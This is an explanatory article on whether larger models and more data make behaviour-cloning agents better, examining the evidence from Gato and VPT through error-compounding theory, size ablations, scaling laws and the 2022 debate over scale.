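# Does bigger mean better in behaviour cloning? The evidence from Gato, VPT and RT-2

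## What is behaviour cloning, and what does it mean to scale it?

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a computer program to act by copying. The training data pairs what a person or another program observed at each moment of a task with what they did next. A model learns to predict the action from the observation using supervised learning, as image classifiers do. BC is the simplest kind of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn behaviour from examples. It dates back to at least 1988, when Dean Pomerleau applied it to autonomous driving.

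The main alternative to behaviour cloning is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. This can fail when rewards are rare. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the video game Minecraft. A player facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to gather one log, and a policy that presses the button at random will do so about once in 2^60 tries. A program that copies human play learns from people who already hold the button down.

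Three large agents trained mainly by behaviour cloning appeared in 2022 and 2023. Gato, from DeepMind, is a single network that plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robot arm. VPT, from OpenAI, plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. RT-2, from Google DeepMind, controls a robot that follows written instructions to move objects around an office kitchen. People often cite these agents as proof that larger models and larger datasets make better agents.

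### The objective

A policy is a model that chooses actions from what it observes. Most modern policies output probabilities, so write π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) for the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ at step t, after the observations o₁ to oₜ. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. BC looks for the parameters that make the following sum, over every step of every demonstration, as small as possible:

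Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Each term is the prediction loss at one step. It is zero if the policy assigned probability 1 to the true action, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

Suppose a Minecraft player attacks a tree, attacks again and then walks forward, and the policy gave those three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, 0.105, 0.223 and 2.303, which add up to 2.631. Nearly all of that comes from the third step, where the policy favoured another attack. If training raises the probability of walking forward from 0.1 to 0.3, the total drops to 1.532. The loss can't always reach zero. If half the players in some situation turn left and the other half turn right, the best possible policy gives each action a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 every time.

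The sum covers only recorded situations, and a policy can do reasonably well on it while behaving strangely. Baker and colleagues ran into this with their early clones. Human players neither press a key nor move the mouse in 35% of their recorded actions, but the clones were often idle more than 95% of the time, and the team had to remove idle frames from the data.

### Why acting is harder than predicting

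A policy's actions affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change which photograph comes next. This can lead to compounding error. If a self-driving car drifts a little towards the verge, it sees views that are rare in the demonstrations, because good drivers rarely drift. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and the car may drift further.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. If the task lasts T steps, each with a cost between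 0 and 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for the T² term. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the maximum loss of 1 on each of the T−t+1 steps from t onward. Summed over t, the expected loss is at most εT², and also at most T because there are only T steps.

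With ε at 0.001, or one mistake in a thousand steps, that sum comes to about 5 lost steps in a task of 100 steps and about 368 in a task of 1,000. If each mistake lost only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. A thousand steps is not a long task in Minecraft, where a proficient player needs a median of 970 actions to make a crafting table, one of the first useful items in the game.

The bound describes the worst case. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches it, but many tasks are more forgiving. If the demonstrator could take over after any single wrong action and limit the extra damage to u, the bound would shrink to uTε, which grows only linearly with T. But ε must then be measured on the states the policy itself visits, and getting it low there usually takes an expert who can label those states. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger runs the policy, asks the expert what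 to do in each state it reaches, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. This isn't possible with old web videos, because the players aren't available to label new states.

Later theory gives plain BC better guarantees, provided the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, a condition that bears directly on model size. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed BC with the logarithmic loss above. For a deterministic demonstrator, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, they reduced the quadratic dependence on T to a linear one. When the total reward stays within a fixed range, however long the task, the dependence disappears. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports strong dependence on task length in experiments where the network cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, and suggests that this may matter more than a shortage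 of data.

Probably the best theoretical reason to expect larger policies to act better is that a network with too few parameters can't represent a skilled demonstrator's behaviour. But a network can also imitate poorly because the demonstrator knew something the policy never observes, and extra parameters won't help with that.

Continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, cause further problems. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when a smooth, deterministic policy copies a smooth, deterministic expert, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. RT-2 instead divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and chooses among them. The result may therefore not apply to RT-2, but the binning introduces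 a rounding error, which *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) tries to control.

All these bounds fit one pattern, which *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) writes as C(H)·ε. Here H is the length of the task (T above) and C(H) describes how fast errors compound. More parameters or more data mostly affect ε. C(H) depends on how long and how forgiving the task is, and on design choices such as having the policy commit to several actions at a time. So a larger model might predict much better but act only slightly better, if mistakes did little harm to begin with. A small improvement in prediction could also make it act much better. In the 1,000-step example, halving ε to 0.0005 saves about 155 of the 368 lost steps.

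### What "scale" can mean

People use the word "scale" for at least five different things, and a large project tends to raise several of them at once.

Scaling behaviour cloning usually means increasing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It can also mean increasing the amount of data, measured in hours or steps. Repeated passes over the same recordings add training hours but no new play, so two passes over 70,000 hours count as 140,000 hours of training. Getting more data can also mean accepting less accurate data. Web videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which infers each action from the frames before and after it, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of video. It got 90.6% of keypresses right on held-out recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when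 the expert's recorded actions are noisy, any method that learns from recordings alone can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. An IDM's mistakes aren't really random noise, so the theorem points to a possible risk for VPT but doesn't estimate its size.

The variety of training data is separate from its amount. A policy learns different things from a thousand recordings of one cup than from ten recordings each of a hundred objects. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) varies them separately in two robot tasks, clearing rubbish and fetching drinks, by changing the number of objects (from 1 to 16) independently of the number of demonstrations per object. The experiments required training 76 policies.

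Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of inputs the network processes. A model with a billion parameters therefore uses ten times the compute of a model with 100 million if both see the same data. The claim that larger models do better at equal data is rather weak, because the larger model also used more compute. To test whether size is the best use of compute, one would have to give the smaller model ten times the data and compare again.

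The last meaning of scaling is pre-training on other data. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) took vision-language models, which had already learned from images and text on the web, and trained them further to output robot actions. The resulting model is called a vision-language-action model (VLA), and its pre-trained part is the backbone. Using a large backbone adds both parameters and whatever the backbone learned from the web.

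### Size ablations and scaling laws

Researchers usually test the effect of size with a size ablation, in which they train several versions of one system that ideally differ only in parameter count, then compare them. The result can depend on whether they test the models directly after pre-training (zero-shot) or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. In VPT, the ranking of the sizes reversed between the two tests.

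A scaling law is more ambitious. It is a formula, usually a power law, that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to predict the loss of runs nobody has done yet. The precedent comes from language models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues made such laws popular in 2020 and concluded that extra compute should go mainly into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in the work known for its model Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that four times the compute buys a model twice as large and twice as much data. Pearce and colleagues put the disagreement down largely to parameter counting, since the 2020 analysis left out the embedding parameters, which turn words into numbers. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given budget is the compute-optimal one. One form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted makes the trade-off easy to see:

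Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, α, β and E are constants to fit, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, such as the loss from the left-or-right choice above. If α were 0.3, ten times the parameters would halve A/N^α and leave B/D^β unchanged. With the data held fixed, growing the model therefore cannot bring the loss below B/D^β + E, and comparing two model sizes gives little idea of how close the loss is to that limit.

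### The claim

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Pearce and colleagues cite Gato, VPT and RT-2 as their examples of BC at scale. They write that such works typically show the benefit of scale "through ablations over a few model sizes", judged by how well the agent performs afterwards, and so confirm the intuition that "bigger is better". Language-model researchers can do more, since for a given increase in compute they can choose the right model size and predict the resulting performance. Pearce and colleagues trained whole families of models to narrow that gap.

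"Bigger is better" can be a narrow claim or a broad one. The narrow claim is that the larger versions of these three systems did better on the tests their makers chose. The broad claim is that enlarging a behaviour cloning agent improves its behaviour in general, and by a predictable amount. People who cite the three agents often don't distinguish between the two. The table shows what each team compared. No two teams used the same kind of data or the same measure of performance.

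| Agent | Domain | Source of data | Sizes compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | Video games, simulated control, a real robot arm, dialogue, image captions | Mostly recordings of other trained programs, some human demonstrations, plus text and images | 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters | Score relative to the demonstrator's, averaged over domains |
| VPT (2022) | Minecraft, with mouse and keyboard | About 70,000 hours of web video, with actions inferred by an IDM that learned from 1,962 hours of contractors' play | 71 million, 248 million and 0.5 billion parameters | Prediction loss; items collected and crafted, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning |
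| RT-2 (2023) | A mobile robot arm in an office kitchen | Human demonstrations on 13 robots over 17 months, plus web images and text | 5 billion and 55 billion parameters | Success rate with unseen objects, backgrounds and environments |

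## What did Gato show about model size?

DeepMind introduced Gato in May 2022 as a "generalist agent" that handles 604 tasks with one set of weights. The team compared three sizes of the network in two settings, and the larger versions generally did better. But in other experiments, a small network came close to a perfect score on one set of tasks, and changing the training data while keeping the size fixed made a large difference on another.

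### How Gato works

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of input represented as numbers. Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word. Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered left to right and top to bottom. Button presses are already recorded as whole numbers.

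Robot movements and sensor readings vary continuously, so Gato has to round them. It divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 upward, to keep them apart from text. A motor command of 0.3 lands in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can lie far outside that range, and Gato first compresses them with this formula, where sgn(x) is the sign of x:

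F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(256·100 + 1)

Readings of 0.1, 1 and 10 become about 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68. Small differences near zero survive the rounding, and large values still fit.

A recorded episode then becomes one long sequence. Each time step has observation tokens, a separator and action tokens. An 80 by 64 pixel image gives 20 patches, so a game step with one such image and one button press takes 22 tokens. Gato trains on stretches of 1,024 tokens, enough for 46 of these steps.

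The training objective is the prediction loss from the previous section with a mask added:

−Σₗ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here sₗ is the token at position l. The mask m(l) is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 if it is part of an image, a sensor reading or a separator. In the game above, only one token in 22 counts towards the loss. The loss therefore trains Gato to predict actions and text, but doesn't directly train it to predict what it will see next.

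Several tasks can look identical at the start. For example, the same simulated arm in the same scene might have to open a drawer or push a button. Gato gets a prompt, rather than a label, to identify the task. In a quarter of the training sequences, the team added part of another episode to the front, from the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these parts came from the end of an episode, where the finished task is visible. At test time, the team by default prompted Gato with a successful demonstration. Gato then receives the first observation, generates the action tokens one by one, and gets the next observation from the environment.

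The team hoped that a prompt with a few demonstrations might also teach Gato a new task. But a demonstration takes up so many tokens that too little of it fits into the context, so they had to fine-tune the network on new tasks instead.

The largest version of Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The team limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time, which requires a new command every 0.05 seconds. Even after the team cut Gato's history on the robot to a single step and had it produce a whole action at once, it took about 0.01 seconds too long for each command. The team didn't test whether returns keep growing with larger models.

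### Who or what did Gato copy?

Control tasks made up about 85% of Gato's training mix, and text and images made up the rest. People wrote the text and captions, but programs produced nearly all the control recordings that DeepMind documented.

| Domain | Demonstrator |
|---|---|
| Atari games | A reinforcement-learning agent that trained for 200 million steps on each game |
| DeepMind Lab (3D tasks in first-person view) | One reinforcement-learning agent that had trained on 18 tasks and then played 255 |
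| Control Suite (simulated bodies) | Reinforcement-learning agents |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | A scripted bot with access to extra information |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | Reinforcement-learning agents with access to the simulator's internal state |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | An agent that had learned from human demonstrations |

The possible exception is Playroom, a simulated room in which an agent follows instructions. DeepMind's earlier Playroom research used recordings of people giving each other instructions, so people may have supplied these data too, but the appendix on data collection has no entry for it. Playroom is only one of the 604 tasks. Human behaviour influenced the Manipulation Playground data indirectly, through the agent that had learned from people.

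The team recorded many of the reinforcement-learning agents while they were still learning, so the raw data contained a lot of bad play. To remove it, they kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert return. They defined expert return as the highest average return over any run of consecutive episodes, where the run's length was 1,000 episodes or a tenth of the total, whichever was smaller. For example, if an Atari game had 20,000 recorded episodes and the agent's best run of 1,000 averaged 400 points, they left out every episode below 320 points.

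Gato is weak evidence about learning from people. Its demonstrators were mostly neural networks, so a neural network can represent their behaviour, and the filter had discarded their failures. Human recordings are less uniform. A few of the demonstrators also had an advantage over Gato, such as the BabyAI bot, which computes optimal solutions from information missing from the observations.

### What did the size comparison measure?

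The team trained three versions of the network, which differ in more than their parameter count.

| | Smallest | Middle | Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 79 million | 364 million | 1.18 billion |
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Width of each layer | 768 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads per layer | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters relative to the smallest | 1 | 4.6 | 14.9 |

All three models used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 524 billion tokens each over the million-step training schedule. The maximum learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, varied with model size. This is normal, since the best learning rate usually depends on the size of the network.

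The team ran each model on every control task and expressed its return as a percentage of the expert's. They averaged these percentages within each domain, then across domains, to get one score per model. At equal numbers of training tokens, larger models scored clearly higher, and the team called the improvement significant. They published the scores as curves plotted against training tokens, with no table of values, so the gain from each increase in size is known only roughly.

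The average gives every domain the same weight, so Sokoban, a single box-pushing task, counts as much as all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks in the training set. A larger model could therefore raise the average by the same amount by improving a lot in a few small domains or a little in every domain.

The comparison used only training tasks, so it measures how well a network of a given size can store and reproduce hundreds of policies. It doesn't measure performance on new tasks. It also compares models after the same number of training tokens, by which point the largest had used about 15 times as much compute as the smallest.

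The team trained each version once because repeating the whole experiment would have cost too much. They reported no statistically significant variation between different models tested on subsets of the tasks. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, especially as the three sizes came out in the expected order.

The Gato paper reports returns rather than prediction loss on held-out data because that loss did not correlate well with returns on the held-out tasks. A scaling law for loss may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's performance.

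### Does size help with adaptation?

The second comparison used a simulated version of a robot stacking benchmark. An arm is given a red, a green and a blue object and has to put the red one on the blue one. The objects have odd shapes, and a policy that works for one set may fail with another. Gato had trained on this task with other shapes. The team fine-tuned each model size on different numbers of episodes with the test shapes, from 1 to 5,000.

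Larger models needed fewer episodes to adapt, and the 79M model did clearly worse than the other two. The pattern broke once, when the performance of the 364M model dropped after fine-tuning on a single episode. The team attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of that one episode. With only three models, the trend depends a lot on each one. Still, this is the better evidence for size of the two comparisons, because the object shapes were new.

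The full-size model matched the expert's performance after 10 episodes and exceeded it after 100 or 1,000, then declined slightly at 5,000. The expert had trained only on the original shapes, so it was a baseline rather than the best available policy for the new ones.

To teach Gato a new stacking task, people spent 2 hours and 45 minutes using a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations of a real robot stacking the blue object on the green one. Gato's earlier stacking data all showed red on blue. After fine-tuning on the new demonstrations and some simulated ones, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A behaviour cloning policy trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes lifted it, but almost never finished a stable stack.

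The gap between 60% and 0.5% is too large to be noise. It measures the effect of pre-training, which for Gato included many thousands of episodes of the same robot stacking similar objects. The experiment didn't include a smaller pre-trained model, so it doesn't show how much the extra parameters contributed.

### Specialists and held-out tasks

The same team also trained two specialists, each on data from one domain. The first used the smallest of the three model sizes, 79 million parameters, and learned all 50 tasks of Meta-World, in which a simulated arm does things like open doors and press buttons. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, averaged over the tasks, so a larger model could have gained little on this benchmark. The team knew of no earlier single agent that had come so close to 100% on all 50 tasks.

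The second specialist had Gato's full 1.18 billion parameters and trained only on 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. It fell short only on the seven games where the agents that supplied its training data had also scored below the average human, so the skill of those agents limited its performance.

Gato and the Atari specialist are the same size, so the difference between 23 and 44 comes from their training data. DeepMind's researchers took it as a sign that scaling Gato up may improve it. This is plausible because a network that has to store 604 tasks has less room for each. But Atari was only a small part of Gato's training mix, and Gato probably saw far fewer Atari tokens than the specialist did. Training for longer, or on a larger share of Atari data, might have removed the difference without adding parameters. A larger generalist trained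 on the same mix would have helped decide between these explanations, but the limit that real-time control put on model size kept the team from building one.

The team then tested whether pre-training helps with tasks Gato had never seen. The four held-out tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, an assembly task from Meta-World, an apple-gathering task from DeepMind Lab, and Atari boxing. They compared pre-training on all the data, on data from the same domain only, on text and images only, and no pre-training. To save compute, they used only the 364M model.

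On the pole and assembly tasks, pre-training on all the data worked best, followed by pre-training on the same domain. Pre-training on only text and images didn't help on the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task. On the apple task, pre-training on DeepMind Lab data alone came close to the maximum score, so adding the rest made no visible difference. Text and images alone gave some benefit on this task, and the team suggested this was because the scenes in DeepMind Lab look fairly natural. On boxing, the network without pre-training did better than every pre-trained one. The researchers guessed that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

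In a further test with the stacking robot, again at 364 million parameters, the model pre-trained only on stacking performed best overall, ahead of the general model. This suggests that training on text, games and simulated animals did little to help control a robot arm.

In *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), a post that deliberately argues the sceptical side, Oliver Sourbut interprets these experiments as showing that fine-tuning is fast when pre-training included closely related tasks and slow when it didn't, and that unrelated tasks can make things worse. The boxing and stacking results fit this interpretation. The pole and assembly results fit it less well, because the full mixture beat the same-domain data on both, though only by a little on assembly. As Sourbut also pointed out, four tasks are few for a claim about generalisation, and only one was an Atari game.

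The team's scoring method also inflated the fine-tuned models' results. They tested each model with 10 runs every 100 steps, averaged five tests at a time, and reported the highest average over all 10,000 steps. If a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout, an average over 50 runs would typically be off by about 7 points, and the highest of 20 separate averages would be about 63%. The team scored all the models this way, so their ranking may be right even if the scores are too high.

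### The 2022 dispute

On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on Gato, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He expected that solving the remaining problems of scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can learn and do most of what people can. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces the full thread, which replied to an opinion piece that had compared Gato to a games console with 600 games.

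People who quote De Freitas's first line usually leave out the list that follows it. He wanted models that were bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory, more modalities and "innovative data". Gato's comparison of three models bears only on size, and the experiments with specialists bear mostly on data.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with a newsletter post calling the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he admitted that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus complained mainly that Gato was unreliable. It did things across text, images and control that no system had done before, but it also made errors that would alarm a parent if a child made them. Later, in *What "Game Over" for the Latest Paradigm*, he granted that the idea of scaling remained popular largely because bigger models had kept doing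 more impressive things.

People who had studied the experiments in detail had a narrower argument on web forums. One machine-learning practitioner asked what Gato added to the policies it had copied, since someone could get an equally general agent by putting those policies in a cloud storage folder and writing a short script to pick the right one. For a new task, they could fine-tune the closest policy without training Gato first. In this view, Gato succeeded at distillation, which means copying the behaviour of several models into one, but the data showed almost no benefit from mixing distant tasks.

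Sourbut took a similar view and suggested that Gato might identify each task from recognisable features of its domain's token sequence, such as the number of image patches and the format of the actions, and then handle each task more or less separately. If so, a larger network would score higher on the training tasks simply because it has more room to store them. Sourbut proposed experiments to check this, such as training a simple classifier to identify the domain from the network's early layers.

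Sourbut also questioned whether Gato was small. DQN, an earlier DeepMind system, learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, using a separate network of little more than a million parameters for each game. Fifty-one such networks would have about as many parameters in total as the smallest version of Gato. But DQN played considerably worse than the newer agents that Gato copied, so comparing parameter counts alone favours DQN.

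The defenders answered that Gato was too small to show transfer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, would have been surprised to see much transfer given Gato's number of tasks and parameters, but expected it to appear as models grew and trained on more tasks. The single network would then outperform the folder of separate policies. The independent writer Gwern similarly argued that abilities such as learning from a prompt appear in larger models, and that DeepMind hadn't tested Gato in ways that would reveal them. Gwern also objected to the idea that imitation can never surpass its examples. An imitator can leave out a demonstrator's random mistakes and combine the strengths of several demonstrators, such as one who opens a game well and another who finishes it well.

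The practitioner replied that almost anything improves with scale, and that the important question was whether a generalist would ever become the best way to do a task, given that the same resources could go to a smaller model with more relevant data. Both sides could accept Gato's size comparison and still disagree about this, because the comparison covered only tasks from the training set.

Gato's transfer experiments couldn't settle the matter either. DeepMind used only one model size in the study with the four held-out tasks, so it didn't show whether unrelated data does less harm to larger networks. The only test of size on a new task was simulated stacking, where larger models did adapt faster. But the pre-training data already contained 387,000 simulated episodes of the same arm stacking other shapes, so this test only showed transfer between closely related tasks, which the sceptics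 had never denied.

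## What did VPT show about model size and data?

VPT, like Gato, compared three model sizes. The smallest model played best straight after pre-training, but a short round of fine-tuning reversed the ranking, and the largest then played best. VPT also varied the amount of training data from 1 hour to about 70,000 hours, though the model trained on the most data was seven times the size of the others.

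### How VPT gets actions from video

VPT depends on its IDM to infer the keypresses that web videos lack. Baker and colleagues paid freelance players $20 an hour, recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, and trained the IDM on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

Predicting actions is easier for an IDM than for a policy because the IDM also uses later frames. When a player is about to open the inventory, a policy has only the frames up to that moment and must predict the player's action from them. The IDM also has the next frame, where the inventory fills the screen, which shows that the player pressed E. VPT's IDM processes 128 frames at once, or 6.4 seconds of play, and labels only the middle 64, because frames near the ends have less context on one side. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a BC model, and it explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements on held-out recordings.

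Next, the team searched the web for phrases like "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it showed other game modes, or had logos or the player's face over the picture. Workers sorted 8,800 images into clean and unclean ones, and a classifier trained on those images cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. The IDM then labelled the remaining video. At $20 an hour, recording that much play would have cost $1.4 million.

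The policy learned from these labels by BC. It has about 0.5 billion parameters and the same architecture as the IDM, without the parts that use future frames. It takes images of 128 by 128 pixels as input and picks an action 20 times a second. Training it for thirty passes over the data took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

The format of the actions matters too, and extra parameters can't make up for a bad format. Suppose half the players walk forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each key separately can do no better than press each of the four keys with probability 0.5, so it produces one of the two human combinations only an eighth of the time. VPT instead picks from 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 combinations of keys (the paper misprints the total as 8,461). Each combination includes whether to move the mouse, and a separate output decides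 where.

### How good were the labels?

The IDM got 90.6% of keypresses right, but an overall figure can hide serious errors on rare actions. If players press a key in one frame out of a hundred, an IDM that never predicts that key is still right about it 99% of the time. In *Pixels to Keys* (2026), a study of IDMs on the racing game Trackmania, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues make the same point and complain that researchers often report only an overall figure. Minecraft players open the inventory far less often than they walk, but they can't craft anything without it.

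Baker and colleagues tested the labels more directly by looking at the behaviour they produced. They trained several IDMs on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the same set of videos, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the IDM had learned from at least 10 hours of play. Crafting improved quickly up to about 100 hours and then levelled off. So $2,000 worth of contractor play would probably have been enough, and label quality doesn't seem to have held back basic crafting. The test can't rule out worse labels for rarer activities such as smelting iron. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns generally that an IDM's errors accumulate in unusual situations, where a policy most needs good examples.

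### What could the policy do?

Progress in Minecraft follows a chain of items. A player chops logs, cuts them into planks and uses the planks to build a crafting table. The player can then make wooden tools, followed by stone, iron and diamond ones.

In zero-shot tests, the 0.5B policy got as far as making a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also swam, hunted animals, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet.

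The team then fine-tuned this policy, again by BC, on two smaller datasets. One held about 3,000 hours of web video from the first minutes of new games, labelled by the IDM. After training on it, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and crafted 5.5 times as much overall, but learned no new skills. The other held about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, with their real keypresses. After training on that, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables, crafted 59 times as much overall, and began to make wooden and stone tools.

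If the multiple of 213 applies to the 0.19 above, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times as many as the contractors and more than any player needs. The count measures how readily the policy crafts, which isn't quite the same as how well it plays.

The team trained the same 0.5B model on each dataset, so the gap between 5.5 and 59 comes from the data, not model size. The house-building data had several advantages. Its labels were exact, its pictures came from the same version of the game the team tested on, and many contractors spent their first two minutes making tools.

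### The diamond pickaxe

VPT is best known for making a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. BC alone never made one. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy with reinforcement learning in ten-minute games, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe. They used the 248M model for this because the 0.5B model would have needed too much compute.

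| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Pre-trained on the 70,000 hours | Reward of about 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned on the opening minutes of new games | Reward of about 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The best agent also made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%.

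Reinforcement learning can erase a skill before the agent gets any reward for it. The pre-trained policy was trained on examples of people using furnaces, for example, but an agent that is still learning to chop trees won't need a furnace for a long time. To protect such skills, the team penalised the agent for moving away from the pre-trained policy's action probabilities, and gradually reduced the penalty. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 games and the agent could obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

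The VPT agent that mined diamonds had played about 1.4 million ten-minute games for reward. This is roughly 233,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the web videos. *Agentic World Modeling* is therefore wrong to credit VPT with learning diamond mining "from passive observation alone".

The experiment is strong evidence for pre-training, because the agent learned almost nothing without it. The team ran reinforcement learning at only one model size, so the experiment can't show whether size matters.

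### Three sizes, two rankings

The size comparison is in an appendix. Early experiments had suggested that larger models used compute efficiently for longer, and that training for 30 passes over the data called for 0.5 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues later compared the 0.5-billion-parameter model with two narrower versions. The compute row below is a rough estimate, calculated as parameters times passes.

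| | 71M | 248M | 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of each layer, relative to the largest | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Passes over the 70,000 hours | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Approximate training compute, relative to the smallest | 1 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Batch size | 480 | 640 | 880 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00159 | 0.00183 | 0.00215 |
| Prediction loss on web video | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Prediction loss on contractors' play, before fine-tuning | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
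| Crafting, zero-shot | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Crafting, after fine-tuning on house-building | Worst | Middle | Best |

On the web videos the models had trained on, larger models predicted held-out actions better, as usual. In the game itself the order was reversed, so the model with the lowest loss on web video was the worst of the three players. The 71M model crafted the most and even made a few wooden tools, which the 0.5B model didn't do until after fine-tuning.

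Baker and colleagues think the explanation is visual. Web videos vary in compression, brightness and graphics settings, and may look different from the game engine in which the team tested its policies. A larger model may learn the peculiarities of web video more thoroughly and so perform worse without them. The contractors played in that same engine, which would explain why the larger models also predicted the contractors' actions worse. Fine-tuning on house-building would let each model adjust to the engine's visuals, and the larger models could then benefit from having learned more about Minecraft.

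Another result fits this account. The team measured loss on a separate set of contractor recordings unrelated to building houses. After only a few steps of fine-tuning, all three models improved on this set, and the larger ones now had lower loss. The models had hardly had time to learn new skills, so a reasonable explanation is that they quickly adjusted to how the recordings looked.

Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) ran into the same kind of problem in *Pixels to Play*, where they trained a policy to play many 3D games. They traced a large mismatch between training and play to video compression, which only the training data had, and to two programs that resized images differently. They fixed it by using one resizing program and randomising the compression in training.

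But Baker and colleagues mention that the contractors may also have played differently from people who post videos. Fine-tuning on contractors' play would correct for a different style as well as a different look. Fine-tuning all three sizes on web video could separate the two explanations, because it would leave the visual mismatch in place. If the larger models still did better, the visual explanation would be less plausible. Baker and colleagues compared the sizes only after fine-tuning on contractors' play, and they call their investigation "not conclusive".

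Training length also complicates the ranking, because the largest model, at 0.5B parameters, made 30 passes over the data and the others made 15. The extra training probably doesn't explain the 0.5B model's poor zero-shot play, since its crafting levelled off about a third of the way through training and didn't drop noticeably afterwards. It may explain part of the model's win after fine-tuning, because snapshots from later in its training kept doing better when fine-tuned, even though their zero-shot play had stopped improving.

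The cleanest comparison is therefore between the 71M and 248M models, which made the same number of passes over the data. Here too, the smaller model did better zero-shot and the larger did better after fine-tuning, so extra passes can't fully explain the reversal. But this compares only two models, and the team trained each of them once.

### The data curve and its last point

Baker and colleagues also trained policies on amounts of data ranging from 1 hour to the full 70,000 hours. They tested each policy zero-shot and again after fine-tuning on house-building. Policies trained on more data generally collected more logs, mined more and crafted more. Zero-shot, they made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours. After fine-tuning, policies trained on the full dataset made far more crafting tables and wooden tools than the others, and only they made stone tools.

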